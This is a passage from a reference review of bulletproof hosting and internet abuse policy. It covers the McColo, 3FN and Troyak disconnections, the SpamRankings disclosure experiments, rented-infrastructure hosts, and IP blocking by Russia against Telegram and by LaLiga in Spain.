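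3FN had hosted most or all of the controllers of one large botnet, Cutwail. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) counts the spam that reached a spamtrap, a set of addresses that exists only to attract spam. After the shutdown, spam from the newer version of Cutwail collapsed, and twice stopped entirely for more than eight hours. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its former volume, apparently through new controllers at other providers. On 1 August Real Host, a Latvian provider, went offline. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that Real Host was also believed to have hosted Cutwail's controllers, which would mean they had moved there within two months of the 3FN shutdown.

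### Troyak

Troyak, a provider in Kazakhstan, supplied internet transit to smaller hosts where criminals ran control servers for Zeus, a malware kit for stealing bank logins. On 9 March 2010 two Eastern European networks disconnected Troyak, according to The Register's *Zeus botnets suffer mighty blow after ISP taken offline* (2010). Brian Krebs suspected that police, volunteer researchers or both had coordinated the action (Krebs on Security, 2010).

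The number of active Zeus controllers fell from 249 to 181 in a day. But The Independent's *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* (2010) reported that Troyak found another supplier in less than a day, and about a third of the lost controllers were back within 48 hours. The count still fell further, to 149 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Provider takedown guts Zeus infrastructure*, before rising to 191 on 12 March (Prince, 2010). According to Prince, Troyak found a new supplier each time one dropped it.

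As Troyak's reputation spread, it had more trouble finding networks to connect it. CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life* reports that few were still willing. Troyak's customers were less vulnerable because it was one of five upstream networks serving eight criminal hosts, according to the security firm RSA, cited in eWeek's *RSA Reveals Cyber-crime Infrastructure Behind Zeus Trojan*. Losing Troyak therefore slowed Zeus but didn't stop it.

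### Why the estimates differ

Hines's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (2009) found estimates of the drop in spam after McColo's disconnection ranging from 50% to 75%. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, gave 70%. A press release from the German mail-security firm eleven, carried in Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009), also covers how quickly spam recovered. CircleID (2009) quotes Google's figures on 3FN, and SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam* gives those of the security firm Marshal8e6. MessageLabs, another mail-security firm, measured the effect of disconnecting Real Host.

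| Host | Fall in spam | Return to former level |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | 70% (Google) | four months (Google); under three months (eleven) |
| 3FN, June 2009 | 30% (Google); 15% (Marshal8e6) | under a month (Google); about a week (Marshal8e6) |
| Real Host, August 2009 | 38% (MessageLabs) | three days (MessageLabs); two days (Google) |

Clayton's study explains some of the disagreement over how far spam fell. A company that counts only the spam that gets past its blocklists measures a different fall from one that counts every attempt. Botnets also send to different targets, so each observer receives a different mix of spam. At Spamhaus's spamtrap, Cutwail was one of many botnets, so its collapse hardly affected the total.

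Some firms count spam messages, while others report spam as a share of all mail, which changes much less. Suppose 90 of every 100 messages are spam. If spam falls by 30%, 63 of the remaining 73 messages are spam, or 86%. Packet Storm (2009) notes that MessageLabs found June's spam level unchanged at about 90.4%, while Google reported a 30% drop. MessageLabs also averaged over the whole month, including the days before the disconnection.

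Google's figures for spam after the 3FN shutdown are hard to reconcile. At the end of June, Google said spam had risen 14% from its low point, which would put spam at about 80% of its former volume. Nine months later, Google said spam had rebounded in less than a month.

### Did disconnection only buy time?

Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) described "diminishing returns" from taking down malicious hosts, and the table seems to support this. As a rough calculation, if spam stayed 70% down for two weeks after McColo was disconnected and then recovered steadily over the next sixteen, about seven weeks' worth of spam was never sent. The same method gives about half a day's worth for Real Host.

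A sceptic had immediately predicted something like this in a post to the mailing list of NANOG (2008), a group of network operators. He pointed out that more than a million computers were still infected and expected them to be "spamming again inside of a week". He was too pessimistic about McColo, probably because many of those computers could no longer reach their controllers. Spamhaus explained that the gangs would have to infect new ones with malware that did not look for its controller at McColo's addresses. This is the best evidence that disconnection hindered criminals, since rebuilding a botnet takes work.

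Spammers and criminal hosts also appear to have changed their designs. Google suggested in March 2009 that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, perhaps because they were wary of exposing another host. After 3FN went down, Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos called McColo "the last of the dinosaurs" in iTnews' *Spam server shutdown has little effect* and compared its successors to a many-headed hydra. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) dates the first layered criminal hosts, which divide the business among several companies, to as early as 2008, though most of the spread across resellers came later.

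Criminals may have recovered faster from later disconnections because they had already done the work of redesigning their systems, so the faster recoveries do not show that disconnection was harmless to them. McColo also hosted the controllers of five or six leading botnets, while 3FN hosted those of one, so 3FN's closure would have done less damage even if nobody had adapted. The McColo disconnection was probably a real setback for criminals, but it set them back only once and left later disconnections with less to disrupt.

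Even the claim that spam recovered fully depends on how much spam there would have been if McColo had stayed online. According to Google, spam was growing by 0.3% a day in the third quarter of 2008. At that rate, it would have been nearly 50% above its November level by late March, and a return to the November level would have been only a partial recovery. But Google also described spam as fairly constant before McColo went down, in which case the recovery was complete.

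Comparing disconnected hosts with hosts that kept their transit would have helped to settle this. Researchers would have needed to choose hosts with similar levels of abuse and complaints before any disconnection, then record abuse at all of them for months before and after. Without that comparison, if a host lost its transit in its worst month, a fall in abuse that was coming anyway could be mistaken for an effect of the disconnection. Researchers would also have had to follow each botnet to its new host. Otherwise, controllers that moved from McColo to a comparison host would have raised the abuse recorded there and made the disconnection look more effective than it was.

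The spam figures don't show whether other hosts tightened their abuse controls for fear of being disconnected too. A fair test would have compared hosts that bought transit from Global Crossing or Hurricane Electric, and so had the most reason to worry, with similar hosts that used other suppliers.

### Persuading suppliers and ordering them

McColo's suppliers disconnected it without a court order, soon after they saw the Washington Post's evidence. Getting someone to listen had taken years. Spamhaus thought that only a large joint effort, including the press, could dislodge such hosts. The FTC's case also rested on years of complaints, but the court granted its request within days. The FTC had asked for a ruling before 3 June so that officers could serve the order while police searched the data centre. At its request, the court also ordered suppliers to preserve their records. By contrast,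 Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had set back any police investigations of its customers.

A transit supplier can act on whatever evidence satisfies it, subject to its contract. The court had to find good cause to believe that the FTC was likely to win. This standard is lower than proof at trial, and there was no trial because Pricewert did not defend itself. According to a commentary on FindLaw, Pricewert denied knowingly serving illegal businesses, but nobody tested either side's evidence. Judge Ronald Whyte was stricter about the money the FTC requested. It asked for $2.16m, which equals six years of Pricewert's reported profit of up to $30,000 a month. The court's *Order Determining Amount of Disgorgement for Default Judgment* (2010) halved this to $1.08m because some of the customers had been lawful.

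A US court could order these suppliers to act because they were in the United States. According to the FindLaw commentary, such suits would at best push the crime elsewhere. Persuasion can work across borders, as it may have with Troyak, but any network willing to take the host's money can reconnect it.

Going through the courts helped lawful customers much more, but only after they had been harmed. Within three days of the order, Whyte had heard from some of them and told the FTC to propose a remedy. The *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) put an independent firm in charge of the servers. Customers could get their data back if they paid for the copying and certified that the data was theirs, that they had no other copy and that they knew of nothing harmful in it. Whyte (2010) reports in *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* that by January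 2010 the receiver had handled 59 claims and all but three claimants had their data.

One of the three was Suren Ter-Saakov's company. He said the shutdown was costing him thousands of dollars a day and complained that the FTC had never told the court that Pricewert had lawful customers. In *Order Denying Motions to Intervene*, Whyte (2010) refused to let him join the case but allowed him to comment on the remedy. Ter-Saakov sued Pricewert separately for more than $350,000, and Pricewert did not respond to that suit either. McColo's lawful customers had no receiver to turn to and could take up their losses only with McColo or its suppliers.

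## 2010–2019: abuse rankings, and hosts that hide behind resellers

Blocking and disconnection work by costing a host money. In the 2010s researchers tried a cheaper method. They measured how much abuse came from each network, told the network or the public, and checked whether the abuse fell. This worked on some companies. Meanwhile, criminal hosts were moving onto other people's servers, where researchers could no longer identify them by measuring whole networks.

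### Measuring abuse

To measure abuse at hosting providers, researchers start with a list of addresses or websites flagged as abusive. They identify the company that runs each address's network, then count the entries for each company. A large host has more abuse than a small one because it has more customers, so the total mostly measures size. For example, a host with 50 bad sites among 1,000 has a tenth as many as one with 500 among 1,000,000, but its abuse rate is a hundred times higher (5% versus 0.05%).

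CircleID's *'Notorious Hosting Providers'*, which uses data from January 2025, shows why abuse rankings need to account for provider size and why that is difficult. Of 169,023 blocklisted addresses, 14,030 belonged to Amazon Technologies, more than to any other provider, but they made up only an estimated 0.02% of Amazon's addresses. The highest rate, about 3%, belonged to a Huawei cloud in Hong Kong. These rates are rough because the author estimated each provider's size by looking up four addresses in every block of 65,536, so each sampled address represents about 16,000.

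That 3% is based on three sampled addresses. If the sample had included two or four, the rate would have been 4.7% or 2.3%. The next two providers in the ranking are based on one sampled address each. More than a third of the lookups failed, and the ranking lists Amazon as two companies under different names. Dividing by size corrects the bias against large hosts, but it can put a small host at the top by chance.

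It is also unclear whether to divide abuse counts by the addresses a provider announces, the addresses it uses for hosting, or the number of domains on them. A company that puts thousands of small websites on a few machines may have a very high abuse rate per address but an ordinary one per domain. Researchers at Delft University of Technology worked on this problem for several years, and their 2016 paper on reputation metrics for hosting providers calculates several rates and combines the resulting rankings. They also looked at how long malicious content stays online, which a host can influence even when it could not have prevented the break-in.

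In *ASwatch*, Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015) judged networks by their routing behaviour instead of counting abuse. A criminal host that keeps losing suppliers has to keep finding new ones, and it may announce small pieces of address space for short periods. The researchers used networks already known to be criminal to train software to recognise such patterns in public routing data. This approach can flag a network before many complaints build up, but it cannot detect a criminal host that has no autonomous system of its own and rents a few machines inside a respectable network.

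### The SpamRankings experiments

Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin and several colleagues tested whether publishing abuse figures makes companies act. In May 2011 they launched SpamRankings.net, a website that named the ten networks sending the most spam in a country each month, without adjusting for network size.

Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, describe the first test. They published rankings for four countries, starting between May and July 2011, and withheld the figures for four others. They paired the countries by population and spam volume. The data covered 1,718 autonomous systems and ran to January 2012. They concluded that publication had reduced spam by about 16%.

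| Rankings published | Fall in spam | Rankings withheld | Fall in spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Spam fell everywhere, and it fell most in the Netherlands, where nobody had published rankings. The researchers also had not chosen the countries at random. *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, explains that the rankings needed publicity and that the team's press contacts were in North America and Europe.

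From the start, the average network in the published countries sent about half as much spam as one in the other countries and had more than five times as many addresses. Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of publication at 92% before adjusting for these differences and 16% after. When they used the logarithm of spam volume instead, the adjusted difference was about 94%, which is hard to attribute to a website. The wide variation in these estimates suggests that the method was partly measuring lasting differences between the countries.

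With only eight countries, one local event could also have distorted the result. In 2011, Microsoft and others took down Rustock, the largest botnet known at the time, and worldwide spam dropped by a third. A takedown like that reduces spam most in the countries with the most infected computers, whether or not anyone publishes rankings there.

The study does include an account of how publishing the rankings might reduce spam. The security chief of a medical centre that had topped the list told the researchers that one user's account had been sending thousands of spam messages. The centre asked her to change her password, and the spam stopped immediately. Nobody there had wanted to send spam, and stopping it took almost no effort.

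### A randomised test in the United States

The team's next experiment had a much stronger design. In *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, He, Lee and colleagues (2015) randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups, after matching them to make the groups alike. They did not contact the first group. They emailed each organisation in the second group a private report on its spam, listing the addresses that sent it and the organisation's rank within its industry. Organisations in the third group got a similar report and were told that anyone could look up their results on a public website. The emails went out at the end of January and March 2014.

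The researchers built the rankings from two spam feeds. Each feed gave the number of messages and the number of addresses sending them, which produced four rankings per industry. A company in place *k* out of *n* got *n* − *k* points from each ranking, and the company with the most points ranked worst overall. In an industry of 100 companies, for example, places 1, 3, 2 and 10 would give 99 + 97 + 98 + 90 = 384 points.

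Across all the organisations, neither kind of report made a statistically significant difference over the following six months. The public reports reduced spam among the quarter of organisations that had initially sent the most (48 or more recorded messages a month), but the size of the fall is less certain. He and colleagues write that these organisations sent "only about 30%" of the control group's spam volume, but their table implies a fall of only 25% to 30%. *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, an article by Brooks from the university, puts the fall at a third. The journal version, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), also finds a significant effect among the large spammers.

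Testing one quarter of the sample after finding no effect in the whole can produce false positives, but the researchers had a reason to expect this pattern, since a company at the bottom of a ranking has more to be ashamed of and more spam to cut. Private reports had no significant effect over the six months, even on the large senders. Large senders that received private reports may have cut their spam by about 15% in the first two months after the emails, but whether this drop is statistically significant depends on which adjustments the researchers made. The private warnings may have had only a brief effect.

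Probably very few customers saw the public rankings. The website had 2,370 visitors, and most arrived through direct links, which the researchers took to mean the links in their own emails. The large spammers seem to have responded to the prospect of embarrassment before any customer had complained or left. He and colleagues argue that a better-known website might have had more effect. Alternatively, companies might have stopped worrying once they saw how few people visited the site.

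The experiment is less informative about hosting companies than its size suggests. According to Brooks, the most responsive organisations were technology companies and service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities. Over 90% of spam came from infected computers, so most of these organisations were probably cleaning up their own machines. For a host that tolerates misuse, the abuser is instead a paying customer.

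### Spam and phishing sites in Asia

Choi, He and colleagues (2018), in *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design*, came closest to testing that problem, because they measured phishing websites as well as spam. They started with all 1,262 organisations in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau that had their own ASN and a working email address. They emailed three reports to a randomly chosen half between July and November 2017 and listed those organisations on a public website. They did neither for the other half. Because no group received only private reports, the experiment cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the information itself.

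Spam fell by about 18% among organisations that received the reports, compared with those that did not. The evidence is weak, because a difference this large would occur by chance a little under one time in ten if the reports did nothing, and a second spam feed showed no clear fall. Fewer than half the organisations opened an email, and only 76 of the 565 that received one visited the website. Choi and colleagues estimate that spam fell by 44% among organisations that opened an email, assuming that unopened emails had no effect.

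The researchers also report a much larger reduction among organisations that had been sending spam before the experiment, but their method probably exaggerates it. Organisations with spam in the first half of a year will often have less in the second half, while those with none can only stay the same or get worse. The researchers' equation allows for this difference among organisations that got the reports, but not among those that didn't, so some of the fall they attribute to the reports would probably have happened anyway.

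The number of phishing sites did not fall significantly. Choi and colleagues suggest that the owner of a phishing site may be a legitimate customer from the host's point of view, and that the harm falls on strangers, so the host has little reason to act. Some hosts' terms of service also make customers responsible for whatever happens on their accounts. Choi and colleagues conclude that publicity may not be enough for this kind of abuse and that stronger regulation may be needed.

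This explanation fits the model at the start of this reference, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. One phishing feed had recorded sites at only 58 of the organisations before the experiment, and the other at 89, so even a substantial reduction could have gone unnoticed. According to the second feed, 6 of the 46 hosts that had phishing sites and received reports removed all of those sites within two months of opening an email or visiting the website. The paper gives no matching figure for hosts that received nothing, so it is unclear whether the reports were the cause.

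Of 319 phishing addresses that appeared repeatedly in the data, 42% were on legitimate websites that criminals had hijacked. A host loses no revenue by cleaning up a hijacked site, and the site's owner will usually be grateful. A test of the explanation would have to count these sites separately from accounts that criminals had opened themselves.

### Telling the host about one website

Other researchers tested ordinary abuse notices, which report a particular problem to someone who can fix it. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent notices about some websites that were spreading malware and compared those websites with similar ones they didn't report. Detailed notices with evidence of the infection got more websites cleaned up, and sooner. Notices with minimal detail made almost no difference.

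Çetin and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects clean-up. They sent notices about infected websites from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed notices again led to more clean-ups, but they found no evidence that a better-known sender got better results. Hosting providers that opened the accompanying page of advice were more likely to fix the problem. The advice may have helped, or the providers that read it may have been more diligent to begin with.

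These notices worked without publicity, whereas the private spam reports in the American experiment had no lasting effect. The two results are compatible. An abuse notice identifies one infected website and what is wrong with it, so someone can fix it. To keep spam down for six months, an organisation also has to prevent new infections. That requires a budget, which the prospect of public embarrassment may help to secure.

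### Which providers act on information

In the model, a provider's revenue from abusers, *A*, and the cost of controls, *C*, discourage it from acting. If criminals have broken into a customer's website, *A* is zero and *C* may be an hour of someone's time. The host may not know about the problem, in which case a good notice is enough. If the repair costs more, publicity can give the host another reason to act by putting more of its lawful revenue at risk. The experiments support this part of the model reasonably well, at least for organisations with a lot of spam to remove.

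For hosts whose customers are themselves the abusers, *A* is the rent those customers pay. The Asian experiment found no sign that publicity outweighs that income, though it could have missed a moderate effect. None of the experiments tested bulletproof hosts as a separate group, but there is little reason to expect information to change their behaviour, since they already know what their customers do. A high place in a public ranking might bring them business.

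Rankings can still be useful against such hosts if other companies act on them, for instance if a transit network checks one before accepting a customer. The experiments did not test this. This approach requires bulletproof hosts to appear in the rankings under their own names, and by the end of the decade many no longer did.

### From owned data centres to rented servers

Most of the bulletproof hosts Spamhaus now tracks get their servers, addresses and connections from separate companies and can replace any of them. Owning everything from the building to the network once seemed safest because the host then depended on fewer outsiders, but a building is expensive to leave when police or investigators find it. Arnold calls hosts that own everything "monolithic" and says that a few are still active. Arnold compares two hosts in the Netherlands, the second of which no longer exists.

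| | Host that owned its infrastructure | Host that rented most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Owned and run by its own people | Space in another company's building |
| Servers | Nearly all its own | Partly its own |
| Connection | Several large transit networks, through decoy companies | Resold by the data centre, also through a decoy |
| Addresses | Allotted by the registry and rarely changed | Leased from several brokers |
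| Legal form | Long-lived British, Dutch and Seychelles companies | A disposable American company with anonymous directors |

Splitting up the business also gives each company an excuse. In Arnold's example, the data centre forwards a complaint to the company renting the space, which forwards it to the server's owner. The owner rents out virtual machines and knows only the customer's email address and cryptocurrency wallet. The transit provider says it only carries traffic. Some of these companies may be telling the truth, and others may secretly have the same owners. Spamhaus knows of cases in which police sent a request to one supplier and the bulletproof host found out.

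The decoys can also make it harder for a supplier to cut the host off. One bulletproof host, now defunct, bought its connections through American shell companies that posed as internet providers. When data centres were about to suspend it, the host threatened to sue, arguing that an internet provider is not liable for what its customers do. Lawful data centres had to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the benefit of removing one tenant.

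Renting also defeats the measurements described above. Suppose a criminal reseller has 400 abusive servers. If they are all at one host with 2,000 servers, that host has an abuse rate of 20% and stands out in any ranking. If the reseller spreads them over 400 hosts of the same size, each host has one abusive server and a rate of 0.05%. None of these hosts looks unusual, and no other network would block a whole host over a single server.

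Alrwais and colleagues (2017), in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, responded by looking for criminal activity in parts of a host's network. When a host assigns a range of addresses to a customer or reseller, the registration records often list that range as a separate block within the host's network. The researchers trained software to recognise criminal blocks from these records and the history of the domains that had used the addresses. They found that criminal customers moved from block to block and that hosts reused the abandoned blocks. With this method, an outsider can complain about a specific block instead of a whole network. The method works less well when the records are wrong, and Arnold says some address brokers keep records so poorly that even the broker's own involvement doesn't show up in them.

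MaxiDed, the reseller that police shut down in 2018, is the best-documented example of the rented model. Noroozian and colleagues thought that a small rise in costs might put such a business out of operation. But customers who already paid 40% to 54% more for permission to abuse a server might well have accepted another increase. Higher costs would have closed MaxiDed only if it could not pass them on, perhaps because a rival had avoided them. The alternative was to press its main suppliers to check new customers more carefully and look for resellers whose machines kept attracting complaints. MaxiDed could still have bought elsewhere, but it would have had to keep finding suppliers that did not check.

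Address brokers have made it even easier for hosts to replace their addresses. When one broker ends a lease, the host takes addresses from another, which Arnold calls "IP broker hopping". He therefore doubts that freezing or withdrawing addresses would do much good. Some brokers have improved their checks after receiving many fraudulent applications, but he says that addresses remain affordable and easy to get. In August 2025, however, an American bulletproof host bought addresses it had previously rented, apparently to keep them, and a host that does this has more to lose from a listing.

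### A Dutch host after a police raid

The older of the two Dutch hosts in Arnold's comparison is a rare case of a bulletproof host that changed its conduct. Police raided it in 2020, and Spamhaus reports that it then largely cleared its network of malware, phishing and botnet controllers. Since then it appears to have limited customers' abuse mostly to pirated content and similar material, which security researchers watch less closely.

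Arnold describes the host as lying low to avoid being shut down completely, and he still counts it as bulletproof. The host seems to have dropped the customers most likely to bring the police back and kept the others. This doesn't seem like reform, since it still serves pirates, but it isn't quite concealment either if Spamhaus is right that the phishing sites and botnet controllers left the network. A public ranking was unlikely to have this effect, because the host already knew what its customers were doing. The raid gave it reason to think it could lose the whole business if it kept the riskiest ones.

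This host would do much better in an abuse ranking based on phishing and malware, and people who might have lost money through its network benefited, though how much depends on where the departing customers went. If they rented servers through a reseller the following week, the raid cleaned up one network and left the total amount of phishing about the same. Spamhaus does not say what happened to these customers.

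## 2018–2026: blocking addresses that belong to large clouds

A customer who leaves a small host can rent from Amazon or Google, or put a website behind Cloudflare. Few networks would choose to block those companies, which is why the very large cloud in the model above has such a low *p*. But a government or court can order every network in a country to block their addresses at once, regardless of the harm to those networks. Russia did this in 2018 to stop a messaging app, and Spain and Italy have since done it to stop pirated football. The blocks cut off a great many lawful websites and seem to have changed the largest providers' conduct very little.

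### Why address blocking becomes blunt

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, which sits between websites and their visitors. When someone opens a site that uses it, the browser connects to a Cloudflare address and sends the site's name. Cloudflare then fetches the page from the customer's own server or sends a stored copy. Thousands of sites can share one address because Cloudflare uses the name to tell them apart. A network that blocks the address drops requests without checking the name, so its users can't reach any of those sites.

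*Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* described this problem in 2004 and added that an outsider cannot reliably find out how many sites share an address without the host's help. The number of sites sharing an address has grown since. Cloudflare's head of policy, Starzak, told TechRadar that some addresses have "hundreds of thousands, or even millions of domains behind them" (*La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*).

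A customer who rents a cloud server can replace it within minutes with another at a new address. Suppose a blocker takes 30 minutes to find and block an address, and the customer takes five to move. The customer is online for 30 minutes out of every 35, or 86% of the time, and uses about 41 addresses a day. The cloud may then give the blocked addresses to other customers. The blocker can keep the customer offline by blocking the cloud's whole pool of addresses, but that also cuts off everyone else who uses those addresses.

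*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) checked the addresses on five blocklists and found that almost half hosted a single domain, so blocking them harmed nobody else's website. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied Snowflake, which helps people get around censorship by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers. The paper found that a censor could block over half of the observed relays by blocking 5% of the networks they were on. This would also block about 3.5% of the top million domains, but none of the 100 most popular. The losses rose abruptly once the censor also blocked big clouds such as Amazon.

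### Russia and Telegram

A Russian court banned the messaging app Telegram after it refused to give the security services access to its users' encrypted messages. On 16 April 2018, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing the ban by telling internet providers to block Telegram's own addresses. Telegram kept running through Amazon's cloud, so Roskomnadzor blocked Amazon addresses too. According to Meduza (2018), a Russian news site, it added four address ranges to its blocklist that evening, covering more than 655,000 Amazon addresses.

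Meduza reported that Roskomnadzor then blocked over a million addresses in Google's cloud, and that almost 16 million addresses were blocked in total by the next day. The total was 18.858 million on 20 April, according to a message in the thread *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018* on a mailing list for members of Europe's address registry.

Russians lost services that had nothing to do with Telegram. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) describes people who could not buy cinema tickets and a dentist who could not scan teeth. In *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage*, written for Human Rights Watch, Lokshina (2018) reports that she had trouble buying her child's shoes and checking in for a flight, and that Google Search was down when her husband wanted traffic news. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility for the failures, but its head, Alexander Zharov, told the newspaper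 Izvestia that the agency had been forced to shut down whole networks, some with over half a million addresses that law-abiding companies used.

Telegram mostly kept working. Its founder, Pavel Durov, claimed on 18 April that it "remained available for the majority of Russia's residents", as Fortune (2018) reported. Durov had an interest in saying so, but Meduza and network operators on the registry's list also found it still running.

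After ten days of pressure, Zharov's agency was still negotiating with Amazon and Google. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) quotes the agency as saying that contact with Amazon had "not yet led to positive results, perhaps for political reasons".

Both companies, however, stopped domain fronting that month. Domain fronting hides a connection's true destination behind another site on the same cloud. An encrypted web connection contains its destination's name twice, once in the open when the connection starts and again inside the encryption. An app could put a harmless site's name in the open and the banned service's name inside. The censor saw only the harmless name, while the cloud decrypted the request and sent it to the banned service. To stop these requests, the censor had to block the harmless site, and perhaps the whole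 cloud.

Google said it had never supported fronting, that the technique had worked only because of a quirk in its software, and that a planned update had ended it. Amazon said no customer wants to find someone else posing as its domain, and that malware used fronting to get around blocks. The messaging app Signal used fronting to reach people in several countries that censored it, and Amazon warned Signal that its account could be suspended.

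Developers of the anonymity network Tor noticed Google's change on 13 April, three days before the mass blocking began, so the dates do not support the conclusion that Russia forced Google to make it. Amazon announced its change on 27 April, so the blocking could have influenced it, though Amazon's stated reasons would have applied regardless of Russia's actions. The changes also did little to solve Roskomnadzor's main problem, because Telegram could keep renting new addresses without fronting.

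Russia lifted its ban on Telegram in June 2020. Roskomnadzor said it did so because Durov was willing to help fight terrorism and extremism. Telegram had remained in wide use throughout the ban. The only effect of the blocking that can be shown is about two weeks of broken websites, most of them belonging to people who had no influence over Telegram or Amazon.

### Spain: half a million domains behind a few addresses

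Spain's football league, LaLiga, says its clubs lose €600m to €700m a year to illegal broadcasts. In December 2024 Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona ordered Spain's main internet providers to block addresses used for pirated matches. According to the Coinerella blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, the ruling lists 123 addresses and lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their discretion. Blocking began in February 2025. A month later LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, spoke of blocking about 3,000 addresses every weekend.

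LaLiga and a Telefónica company that sells televised football sued internet providers, including two other Telefónica companies, according to a document of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament. Neither Cloudflare nor the owners of the sites behind its addresses took part in the case. The two Telefónica defendants had little reason to argue that an order was too broad, because their sister company was among the claimants.

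The best measurement of the damage comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit whose volunteers run an app that tests which sites they can reach. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compares connections from Spain and Frankfurt, hour by hour, from January to June 2026. The researchers counted an address as blocked if it almost always answered in Frankfurt but more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed. They also counted addresses where Digi, a Spanish provider, had intercepted the connection and answered with a false security certificate. They then looked up 9.2 million domains to find which used the blocked addresses.

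About 554,500 domains, or 6% of those tested, were unreachable through at least one blocked address at some point during matches. They included sites of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. In a typical match hour, networks blocked only 4 to 20 of the addresses that OONI could test, which was enough to affect over 400,000 domains. How much harm one block did depended on how the provider assigns addresses:

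| Network | Affected domains | Blocked addresses | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 501,305 | 2,218 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon (main network) | 11,647 | 4,286 | 3 |

OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses at 36 organisations. Digi's interceptions account for 7,334 of them, but only about 10,800 domains used those addresses. The half-million figure depends mainly on a few heavily shared Cloudflare addresses that several networks blocked.

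OONI thinks it has underestimated the damage, because it could detect a block only on addresses its volunteers happened to test. But its total also includes the pirate sites that LaLiga was targeting. Many of the other domains probably had few Spanish visitors on a Saturday evening, and most networks lifted the blocks soon after the match ended. The study measures how far the blocks reached but not the losses they caused.

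The site owners themselves compiled the only tally of their losses. *Tebas ha perdido* (Que.es, 2026) reports that a group representing them had collected claims totalling €1,825,762 and considered over €1.3m of this verified. One owner, the software engineer Álvaro Lozano, was launching a campaign through an online form that relied on Cloudflare. His potential customers saw a notice about LaLiga's anti-piracy measures instead of the form, which he felt made him look like a criminal.

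The claims come to about 0.3% of what LaLiga says piracy costs its clubs each year, but the damage should be compared with the piracy that the blocks prevent. LaLiga's figures give little sign that they prevent much. The league attributed 38% of its piracy in Spain to Cloudflare's services in May 2025, according to Piracy Monitor's *Spain*. Tebas still put the share at over 35% in January 2026, according to Associated Press' *Spanish soccer league battles Cloudflare over piracy* (2026). Total piracy may have fallen while Cloudflare's share stayed about the same, but nobody seems to have published evidence of that.

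Cloudflare responded by asking the Barcelona court to annul the order, together with RootedCON, an association that runs a security conference. The court refused in March 2025 because it found no evidence that the blocking had caused any damage, TorrentFreak reports in *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. The parliamentary document says that the two had attached several reports describing harm. The court did not have OONI's figures, which came out more than a year later. LaLiga's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) notes that nobody could appeal against the decision.

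Cloudflare went to the Constitutional Court in June 2025, according to Pastor's *Los bloqueos de IP de LaLiga amenazan la próxima temporada* (2025). On 3 December 2026 LaLiga announced that the court would not hear RootedCON's case because it lacked "special constitutional significance", which such appeals require (statement in Infobae, *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo*, 2026). ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned Cloudflare away without considering the merits. The blocks therefore remain lawful, but the court has not said whether they are proportionate.

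Meanwhile, LaLiga has widened its campaign. In February 2026 it obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN, whose services let users get around blocks, to cut off 16 websites. Reuters' *LaLiga wins court orders forcing VPNs to block 16 alleged pirate sites* reports that the judge ruled without hearing either company and that they cannot appeal. LaLiga has also put pressure on Cloudflare directly, rather than on visitors to other sites that share the blocked addresses. A Madrid court accepted a criminal complaint against Cloudflare by LaLiga and Telefónica's television service, and summoned its chief executive, Matthew Prince. *Spain* (Del Valle, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges €859m in damage and more than a hundred ignored requests.

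Politicians have begun to object. In spring 2026 a committee of the lower house voted for a rule requiring blocks to be technically proportionate and to take account of third parties. Teknofilo's *El Congreso actuará contra los bloqueos masivos de IP de LaLiga* explains that the vote changed no law. The governing Socialists supported it, and the opposition People's Party voted against it but also wants more precise blocks. The blocking still resumed with the new season, and Camiña (2026) reports in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* that it returns every matchday.

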